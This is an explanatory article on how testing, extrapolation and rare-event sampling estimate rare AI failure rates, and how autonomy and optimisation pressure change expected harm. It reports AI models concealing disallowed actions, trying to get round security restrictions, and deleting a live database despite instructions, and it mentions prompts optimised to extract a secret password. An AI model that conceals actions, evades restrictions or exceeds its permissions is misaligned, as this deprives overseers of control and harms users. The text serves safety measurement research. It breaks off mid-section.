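# How autonomy and optimisation pressure affect the probability of rare failures in AI systems

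## What counts as a rare failure, and how its probability is expressed

A rare failure of an AI system is one so infrequent that a test of ordinary size will probably not contain it. Such failures matter most when a system is used very heavily or when a single failure could do great damage. Their frequency and severity depend partly on how long developers and users let the system act without a person checking it, and on how hard its training pushes it towards a high score on some measure. Estimating either effect requires a little probability theory and a few terms from reliability engineering, the study of how and how often machines fail.

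### Systems and terms

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It generates text one short piece at a time, usually choosing each piece at random in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. The same query (an input to the model) can therefore produce different completions (its outputs).

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a database, running a program or sending an email. After each action, called a step, it can read the result and take another. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that a changed tool, an ambiguous instruction or an overly broad permission can undermine an agent even when its model is capable.

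In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for what the developers want. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection favours whatever scores highest on the proxy.

A failure is behaviour that violates what the system's designers or users require, whether or not harm follows. The requirement differs from case to case. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, the engineer and the customer decide what counts as a failure in each study. Pan and colleagues say that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a failure definition, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence.

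A run is one attempt by a system at one task, from start to finish. Exposure is the number of runs, steps or hours in which a failure could occur. Severity is how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can undo that harm. Autonomy is how long and how freely a system acts without a person checking or approving its actions.

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next step or period, given no failure so far. NIST's handbook compares it to a speedometer reading, which holds for one instant and may differ in the next. The handbook reserves the term for items that go out of use when they fail, and uses "rate of occurrence of failures" for systems that are repaired and restarted. Many agents continue after a mistake, so their hazard rate describes only the first failure in a run.

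### Rates and their units

A failure rate is a count of failures divided by an exposure, so it can't be interpreted without the unit of exposure. For example, if an agent fails on average once in 100,000 steps, and each run takes 50 steps and half an hour, it fails on average once in 2,000 runs, or once in 1,000 hours. If it runs around the clock, that is almost nine failures a year.

Published failure rates for AI systems use different units. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that attempts by its model Claude Opus 5 to get round security restrictions, together with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. One run of an agent can contain hundreds of completions. At 200 completions per run, a rate of 0.01% would mean that up to 2% of runs contained such an attempt, or fewer if several attempts occurred in the same run. The *Claude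 Mythos Preview System Card* reports that early versions of that model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed, and then tried to conceal them, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Comparing the two rates would require knowing how many completions make up an interaction.

Aviation has a standard way to express the probability of a failure, which is as an average per flight hour. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, defines this average as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by their total operating hours. In practice, engineers divide the probability of the failure on a typical flight by the length of that flight, so 1 in 100 million on a ten-hour flight becomes 1 in a billion per hour.

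For AI systems, Pan and colleagues suggest expressing failure rates per mile, task-hour or tool call, and they decline to compute rates from incident reports that lack such a unit. Their data cover 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during road tests in California. The companies rank in a different order by number of events than by events per mile.

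### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of every other run. A single run then passes without failure with probability 1 − p. Independent chances multiply, so N runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The expected number of failures, meaning the average over many repetitions of the same N runs, is N × p. For p = one in a million, the two quantities are as follows.

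| Runs (N) | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | about 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | about 63% | 1 |
| 1 billion | indistinguishable from 100% | 1,000 |

The test in the first row is about the ordinary size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries. A test of a thousand queries has a 99.9% chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure.

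In the middle row, the expected number of failures is one, but there is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. Past that point, the chance of at least one failure stops being informative because it cannot exceed 100%. A failure is practically certain in both one billion and ten billion runs, but ten billion runs produce ten times as many failures on average. For any fixed p above zero, the formula approaches 1 as N grows, and the claim that every possible failure eventually occurs starts from this result.

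Real queries do not all carry the same risk. Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model produces a given behaviour when it answers a fixed query once. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). Replacing the separate values with their average can give the wrong result. For example, if one query in a set of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 50% and the rest have zero, the average is 1 in 2,000. The equal-risk formula then gives a 39% chance of at least one failure, but the true chance is 50%.

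### Expected harm

A 1994 dispute over Intel's Pentium processor shows how much an estimate of how often users will meet an error can depend on the assumed error rate and amount of use. The processor gave wrong answers to some divisions because its division table lacked five entries (Pratt, 1995, *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*). Intel assumed that all possible numbers were equally likely and calculated one error in 9 billion divisions. It estimated that an average spreadsheet user, doing 1,000 divisions a day, would meet an error about once in 27,000 years.

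IBM Research (1994) estimated the chance of an error per division by multiplying two probabilities. An error needed a divisor with a particular pattern of binary digits, which sums on ordinary amounts of dollars and cents produced about once in 1,000 times. With such a divisor, about one numerator in 100,000 led to an error. Together these give one error in 100 million divisions. IBM also estimated that a spreadsheet performs 4.2 million divisions in 15 minutes of calculation a day, which shortened the interval between errors to 24 days. The two companies' figures differed by a factor of 90 for the chance per division and 4,200 for the number of divisions a day, so the number of divisions accounts for most of the disagreement. Both companies were guessing at how people used their computers, and IBM conceded that a real user might see many more errors or none.

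The same approach, with safeguards and severity added, gives a general expression for AI systems:

Expected harm = exposure × chance of a dangerous situation × chance of failure in that situation × chance that safeguards miss it × severity

Each probability assumes that the events before it have happened, and severity is the average harm done by the failures that safeguards miss. Pan and colleagues use a shorter version, the probability of a violation times its expected severity. The longer version separates factors that change for different reasons. Suppose an agent makes 10 million runs a year, 1 run in 10,000 is dangerous, the agent fails in 1 dangerous run out of 100, safeguards miss 1 failure in 10, and a missed failure costs $50,000. The expected result is one missed failure and $50,000 of harm a year.

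Autonomy and optimisation pressure can move all five factors, and not always upwards.

| Factor | Greater autonomy | Stronger optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Up: more steps per run, and more runs once no reviewer limits the pace | Up indirectly, if better performance attracts more use |
| Chance of a dangerous situation | Up when the agent has wider access or its own actions lead into unusual conditions | Up if training steers behaviour to places where the proxy and the real goal differ |
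| Chance of failure in that situation | Up if the agent has nobody to consult; otherwise little direct effect | Down where the proxy rewards the required behaviour, up where a failure scores better |
| Chance that safeguards miss it | Up as human checks become fewer | Up if training rewards whatever passes the check, down if developers optimise the safeguard itself |
| Severity | Up when the agent can take irreversible actions or continues long after the failure | Up if greater capability enlarges the consequences, down if the proxy penalises serious harm heavily |

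Because the factors multiply, expected harm can rise even when the model improves. If the chance of failure falls tenfold while exposure rises a hundredfold, expected harm rises tenfold. Removing a reviewer who caught nine in ten failures also raises expected harm tenfold, even if the model stays the same. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone.

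### Conditional and overall rates

The third factor in the expression is a conditional rate, which is how often the system fails once it is in a dangerous situation. The overall rate is how often it fails across everything it does. One gets the overall rate by multiplying the frequency of each kind of situation by the conditional rate within it and adding up the results.

A system that almost always fails in a rare situation can have the same overall failure rate as one that rarely fails in any situation. Suppose system A fails only in a situation that arises once in a million runs, but fails every time it occurs, while system B fails at random in one run out of a million, whatever the situation. An ordinary test of a thousand runs will almost certainly find no failures in either system.

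If customers start using system A in a way that makes the situation arise once in a thousand runs, its overall failure rate rises a thousandfold, while system B's stays the same. Testers who know about the situation can also reproduce it and see system A fail on the first attempt, but they have no such shortcut for system B.

The Pentium behaved like system A. Pratt found that the same flaw caused one error in 9 billion divisions of random numbers, but about one in 400 when he divided whole numbers below 100 after subtracting a millionth from each. Similarly, Anthropic considered the behaviour in its 2026 agent incidents unlikely in ordinary use, even though newer models repeated it at "concerning rates" in a simulation of one incident.

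### Unfinished tasks and harmful actions

An agent that abandons a refund request fails to finish its task, but one that pays the refund to an impostor does harm, even though a simple measure of task completion may count the payment as a success. Rabanser and colleagues observe that agents can cause harm "beyond simply failing their tasks" when they modify data or trigger irreversible effects. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

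Benchmark success rates don't distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. Pan and colleagues note that an agent may reach a correct answer after taking unsafe actions, and that an agent unable to complete a task may still respond safely by stopping or by passing the problem to a person. They count stopping or passing the problem on as reliable behaviour when the system has detected that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. Whether stopping is a failure therefore depends on what the designers required.

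Rabanser and colleagues separately measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the breaches are, then multiply the two to get a risk score. Breaches of low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent with low-severity breaches in 10% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.025, as one with high-severity breaches in 2.5% of tasks, though few people would consider them equally bad. The study also leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

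Expected harm is also an average, so it has the same weakness. Pan and colleagues say that the severity of agents' failures is commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more likely than under a bell curve. In that case, most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a modest sample of failures may contain none of the ones that contribute most to the average.

### Failures that recur

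The formula for the probability of at least one failure treats each run as independent. The Pentium's errors depended only on the digits of the two numbers, so the same division went wrong every time on every affected chip, and repeating it would not reveal the error. Engineers call this a systematic failure. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like.

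Language model failures are partly random and partly systematic. Because models sample their outputs randomly, a given query may produce a failure in, say, 3 out of 100 attempts. But that 3% rate depends on both the model and the query, and every copy of the model shares it, so the failure recurs wherever the same conditions do.

When situations recur across runs, the expected number of failures stays the same, but the failures cluster. Suppose a million runs consist of 1,000 situations, each repeated 1,000 times, and that in each situation the system has a one-in-a-million chance of always failing and otherwise never fails. The expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of seeing any failure is only about 0.1%, compared with 63% if the runs were independent. If a situation does cause failure, the system fails all 1,000 times it occurs.

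Recurring failures are also harder to quantify. According to the standard IEC 61508, as quoted in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic failures, because the events leading to them are difficult to foresee. With a language model, developers can at least measure the elicitation probability of a known query by sampling many answers to it. However, sampling from the model can't show how often users will send similar queries.

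## How large numbers of uses make rare failures expected

A developer who tests a model on a thousand queries and sees no failure has learned little about what will happen over a billion. With 95% confidence, the result rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for OpenAI's ChatGPT. The test result is consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, which at that volume would produce 7.5 million failures a day, and with a rate of one in a million, which would produce 2,500.

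Most tests also take only one answer, or a few, to each query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how many failures this can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They first took the answer each model gives when it always picks the most probable next piece of text, then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five. The number of answers also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 answers per request.

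For most of these requests, then, the chance of a harmful answer was low but not zero. A test that records only whether one answer was acceptable can't distinguish a chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in a trillion. If developers measure the chance itself, they can extrapolate from it even when every answer in the test was safe.

### Worst-query risk and aggregate risk

From the elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of the n queries in a deployment, Jones and colleagues calculate two measures of risk:

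Worst-query risk = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

Aggregate risk = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

The formula for aggregate risk is the earlier one for the chance of at least one failure, written using ∏ to multiply the terms for all n queries.

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ widely. If each of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of eliciting the behaviour, the worst-query risk is only 0.1% but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has a 63% chance and the other 999 have none, both risks are 63%. A developer could find and fix the one bad query in the second case, but no single query accounts for the aggregate risk in the first. Jones and colleagues observed high aggregate risk in experiments where no individual query reliably produced the behaviour.

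Worst-query risk matters most when someone can find an effective query and reuse it. If that query has an elicitation probability of 10%, an attacker needs ten attempts on average to produce the failure. Aggregate risk matters more when a single failure anywhere would be unacceptable. Jones and colleagues also forecast a third quantity, the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

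Worst-query risk, like aggregate risk, grows with n, because a larger sample is more likely to include unusual queries.

### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. One of its main results is that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent values approaches one of three families. They assume the Gumbel family, for which the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially as that value rises. Their method has four steps. All logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise.

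1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p: it is −2.63 for one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for 50%.
2. Rank the m test queries by score. The i-th highest score has a fraction i/m of the test queries at or above it. This fraction is an estimate of S(ψ), the share of all queries that score above ψ.
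3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. Extend the line to the score Q(n) that only one query in n exceeds, and use this as the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The formula for the last step follows from setting S equal to 1/n:

log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b

−log n = a·Q(n) + b

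Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in the final line, which doesn't follow from the line above it. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version. Reversing step 1 turns the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

Because the score is the logarithm of a logarithm, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^-6), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10^-4). In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds. Continuing the pattern gives the following forecasts.

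| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the worst query | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 45% |

The formula gives the same answer. The line through the two measured points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5, so Q(1 million) ≈ −1.00 and p ≈ 6.5%. Reversing the sign of b would change the forecast to 99.7%.

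In this example, a developer whose worst test query fails once in 10,000 attempts should expect some query among a million to fail about once in 15 attempts. But the forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the worst of the 1,000 test queries had failed once in 100,000 attempts instead, −log p would shrink by only a sixth with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, and the forecast for a million queries would be 0.13%, about fifty times lower. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

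### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries intended to extract information about it. They then divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and used each evaluation set to forecast the worst query in the matching deployment set. They ran these tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

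Estimating an elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so most of the experiments instead used the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence. The model's next-word probabilities give this figure in a single pass. This probability excludes every other wording of the same information, so it understates the real risk.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues extrapolated from a bell curve fitted to all the scores in the evaluation set. They call this the log-normal method. It relies on typical queries, whereas the extreme-value method uses only the worst ten. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

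| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the 28% that fell outside a factor of ten were wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

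Underestimating risk can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back, so the direction of an error matters for safety, not only its size. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku measured something closer to the quantity of interest. Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained a keyword that indicated useful information. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When some deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no evaluation query did, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three times out of four.

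The method also worked without adversarial queries. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model would do in open-ended work.

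None of these experiments tested extrapolation from a thousand queries to a billion. The largest deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets, and the queries in both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since this means extending the line only somewhat further on a logarithmic plot. However, this assumes that the trend holds for queries nobody has tested, and real users may change what they ask once a model is available.

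### Why the forecasts run high, and when they run low

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the method mathematically and found that it tends to over-predict. The bias appears for practically any combination of test size and deployment size that a developer would choose, including a deployment 100 times the size of the test with ten fitted scores. Part of the reason is that random scatter in the ten highest scores makes the least-squares line flatter than the true tail. A flatter line reaches a share of one in n at a higher score, which raises the forecast.

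The 34% underestimation rate fits this account. Jones and colleagues assumed that an unbiased forecast would be too low half the time. But Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds on average, and the chance that at least one query exceeds it in a deployment of n queries is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would therefore be below the worst query's score 63% of the time, so a developer shouldn't read it as an upper limit. A method that is too low only 34% of the time must tend to overestimate Q(n), which is the safer direction.

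The method over-predicts more if the frequency of high scores falls faster than a straight line on the logarithmic plot would imply, and less if it falls more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several measures, including toxicity, on a million real chatbot conversations and found that the shape of the tail varied greatly between measures and between sample sizes. A correction that works for one kind of failure may therefore be wrong for another.

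The dangerous errors occur when a rare group of queries has a much higher failure rate than the rest. If the test contains no queries from this group, the fitted line describes only the ordinary queries.

In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's two examples, a program had to cross a small grid to reach a goal without entering any traps. Most layouts had no traps, but about 1.5 in 1,000 had many. An evaluation set contained an average of 0.15 layouts with many traps, so about 86% of evaluation sets contained none. A deployment set contained about three.

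In the other example, a language model had to keep a password secret. A few of the prompts were strings of text that Schwarzer and Niekum had optimised to extract it. For one password, the line fitted to the test prompts predicted a 35% probability that the worst deployment prompt would make the model reveal the password, but the true probability was 93%.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. The training penalises the gap between the forecast and the actual worst cases in a larger set. On its own, this penalty often made models more predictable by making them fail more, because the forecasts tended to be too high and raising the true failure rate closed the gap. They therefore blocked any change that would have increased a query's risk. With that restriction, training a language model with 0.6 billion parameters reduced the squared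 error of the worst-case forecast about sixtyfold. It also reduced the worst leak probability as much as training aimed directly at preventing leaks did.

Both experiments were small and used artificial rare groups. The training also used examples from the rare group, so it doesn't help with a group nobody has thought of.

### Sampling rare outputs deliberately

Extreme-value forecasts need an elicitation probability for every test query, which takes many samples to measure when failures are rare. According to Liu and colleagues, estimating a probability of around 1 in 100,000 by direct sampling may take about a million answers to a single query. Several methods published in 2026 need fewer answers because they deliberately produce the rare outputs and then correct the estimate to account for this.

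Most of them use importance sampling. The tester draws answers from a second model, the proposal, which fails much more often than the model under test. Each failing answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

Estimated probability = (1/k) × the sum, over the failing answers among k samples, of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the proposal)

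For example, suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the proposal gives it once in five. In 500 attempts, the original would produce it 0.05 times on average, so a direct test would usually find nothing. The proposal would produce it about 100 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/5, which is 1/2,000. The estimate is then 100 × 1/2,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

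Angell and colleagues create the proposal by activation steering. They take the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, and add a multiple of it to that activity while the model is writing, which makes the model more willing to give harmful answers. Too much steering would make its answers unlike anything the original model would write, so they also blend the steered model with the original and can switch back to the original after the first few words. An automatic search over a tenth of the queries selects the settings that should give the most stable estimates.

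The method's estimates for the 313 harmful requests generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, but it used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and for made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and its advantage over direct sampling in these cases was largest when the behaviour was rarest.

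These comparisons don't verify the smallest estimates. If the true rate is one in 10,000, then 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average, so they can't confirm rates much lower than that. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack for commercial systems. It depends on another language model to judge which answers are harmful, and Angell and colleagues point out that a capable misaligned system might produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise.

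### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

Importance sampling is correct on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the original can, but individual estimates can still be badly wrong. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with probability 1 in 20,000. The proposal raises the first to one in five but lowers the second to one in a million. A test of 500 samples will almost always contain only the first kind of failure, so its estimate will be about half the true rate. In about one in 2,000 tests, the second kind will appear with a weight of 50, and the estimate will be roughly a thousand times too high.

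Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. A tester can't rule it out by inspecting the weights in a sample, because the most troublesome failures are missing from the sample. The problem resembles the missing group of queries in extreme-value forecasting, but here some of the possible answers to one query are missing.

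Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a different approach, borrowed from statistical physics. They studied how often a very small model trained on children's stories wrote hard-to-read text. They cut an existing story at some point, had the model write a new ending, and kept or rejected the new version by a rule that favoured harder text. They repeated this with an increasingly strong preference, which produced many extreme stories, and used a statistical correction to calculate how often the original model would have written them.

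This procedure used about as much computation as 4.2 million ordinary samples but reached much further into the tail. According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to reach completions estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion. Many of the hardest texts were one syllable repeated dozens of times, to which the model assigned a fairly high probability even though nothing like them appeared in the training stories. The basic procedure needs only the model's outputs, so outside researchers could in principle apply it to a commercial system.

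The most extreme estimates are approximate. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their simulations, some of these estimates changed by nearly 100%, and there was no independent measurement to compare them with. Yang and colleagues later tested the procedure on events whose true probability they could calculate. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They think it missed these events because it searches by making small changes to an existing text, which rarely lead to an isolated group of failures.

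Yang and colleagues chose simple events so that they would have reliable answers to check against. A typical event was one particular word, or part of a word, appearing in a short passage. Researchers can calculate how often this happens from a model's next-word probabilities, even when the rate is one in a billion. Their own method retrains the model to favour the event while limiting how far it drifts from the original, then uses the retrained model as the proposal.

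For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this method took on average over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, including retraining. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. The advantage was much smaller when the event required several words. For a set of three words in any order, the reduction was at most elevenfold, and for the more common combinations retraining used more computation than it saved.

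The method also needs a signal that points towards the failure. This is easy to supply when the failure is a particular word, but harder when it is something like an agent deleting important data. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, as the signal. The models they tested had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the longest passages were 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

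Estimates can also go wrong if testers later change their definition of failure, because samples from a proposal built around the old definition may contain few of the newly included cases. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure, which made failures about seven times as common. When they reused the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low.

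Their alternative, weighted ensemble sampling, does not use a proposal. The original model writes many answers in parallel. At intervals, the procedure groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, copies those in under-represented groups and drops some from crowded ones. It adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. After the same change of definition, estimates from the reused samples differed from the reference value by 1% to 14%.

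This method also has limited precision. On one story task with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, the average estimate from its best version was within 1% of the reference rate. But estimates from individual runs varied by more than the failure rate itself, and about 6% of runs found no failures. The reference rate came from about a million direct samples, only 13 of which were failures, so the close agreement was partly luck.

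### From one wording to many

These sampling methods estimate the risk of a fixed query, and that risk can depend heavily on the exact wording. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary, non-adversarial paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A very low estimate for a single query is therefore weak evidence about what happens when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

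Testers can deal with this by combining the two approaches, using importance sampling to measure many queries with little compute and extrapolation to cover the queries they haven't seen. Angell and colleagues took a step in this direction by estimating the risk of 7,725 paraphrases and using 30% of them to predict the chance that the highest risk among the rest would exceed various thresholds. The predictions were accurate, but the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the measured set, and the same paraphrasing model produced both. The experiment therefore tested the individual estimates more than it tested extrapolation to a large deployment.

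The published experiments also concern single answers, most of them short. Angell and colleagues extend their estimate to conversations, where the weight of a failure is the product of the weights of its turns, but they didn't test this version. Yang and colleagues warn that small mismatches between the proposal and the original model likewise multiply over a long output, making the weights increasingly erratic. An agent that takes hundreds of steps would make this problem considerably worse.

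## How failures accumulate over long tasks

An agent that takes hundreds of steps has hundreds of chances to fail in a single run. If one failed step ruins the run, the earlier formula for independent runs also applies to the steps. When each of n steps succeeds independently with probability q, all n succeed with probability q^n.

| Chance of failure per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
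|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, an agent can afford only about one failure in 10,000 steps.

The formula works best for batches of unrelated jobs, such as paying 100 invoices. In most long tasks, steps differ in difficulty, an early misunderstanding affects many later steps, and the agent can repair some of its mistakes. So researchers also measure directly how success changes with task length.

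### Time horizons

Most of this evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and compares their success with the length of each task, measured by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The 80% and 99% horizons are the shorter task lengths at which the curve predicts success rates of 80% and 99%.

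Task lengths are in human working time, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. It also doesn't measure whether an agent can do 12 one-hour problems in a row, because METR excludes tasks that someone could easily split into independent pieces.

The curve that METR fits to each agent's results is a logistic curve on a logarithmic time scale:

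Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which describes the current set of 228 tasks, puts h at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Among models released since 2023, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days.

The estimates have become less precise as horizons have grown. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. METR's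 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

### A constant hazard rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the decline in success on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Its success rate then halves over a fixed length, just as a radioactive substance decays. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

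S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further "nine" of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by ten.

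Ord fitted this curve to published results for six agents. It matched them roughly as well as METR's curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he made no formal statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

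Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. A constant hazard fit the human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

### A falling hazard rate

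In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for components whose risk of failure changes with age. It adds a shape parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

Textbooks usually write this as exp(−(λt)^k), where λ sets the overall level of the hazard. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard rises during the task if k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1.

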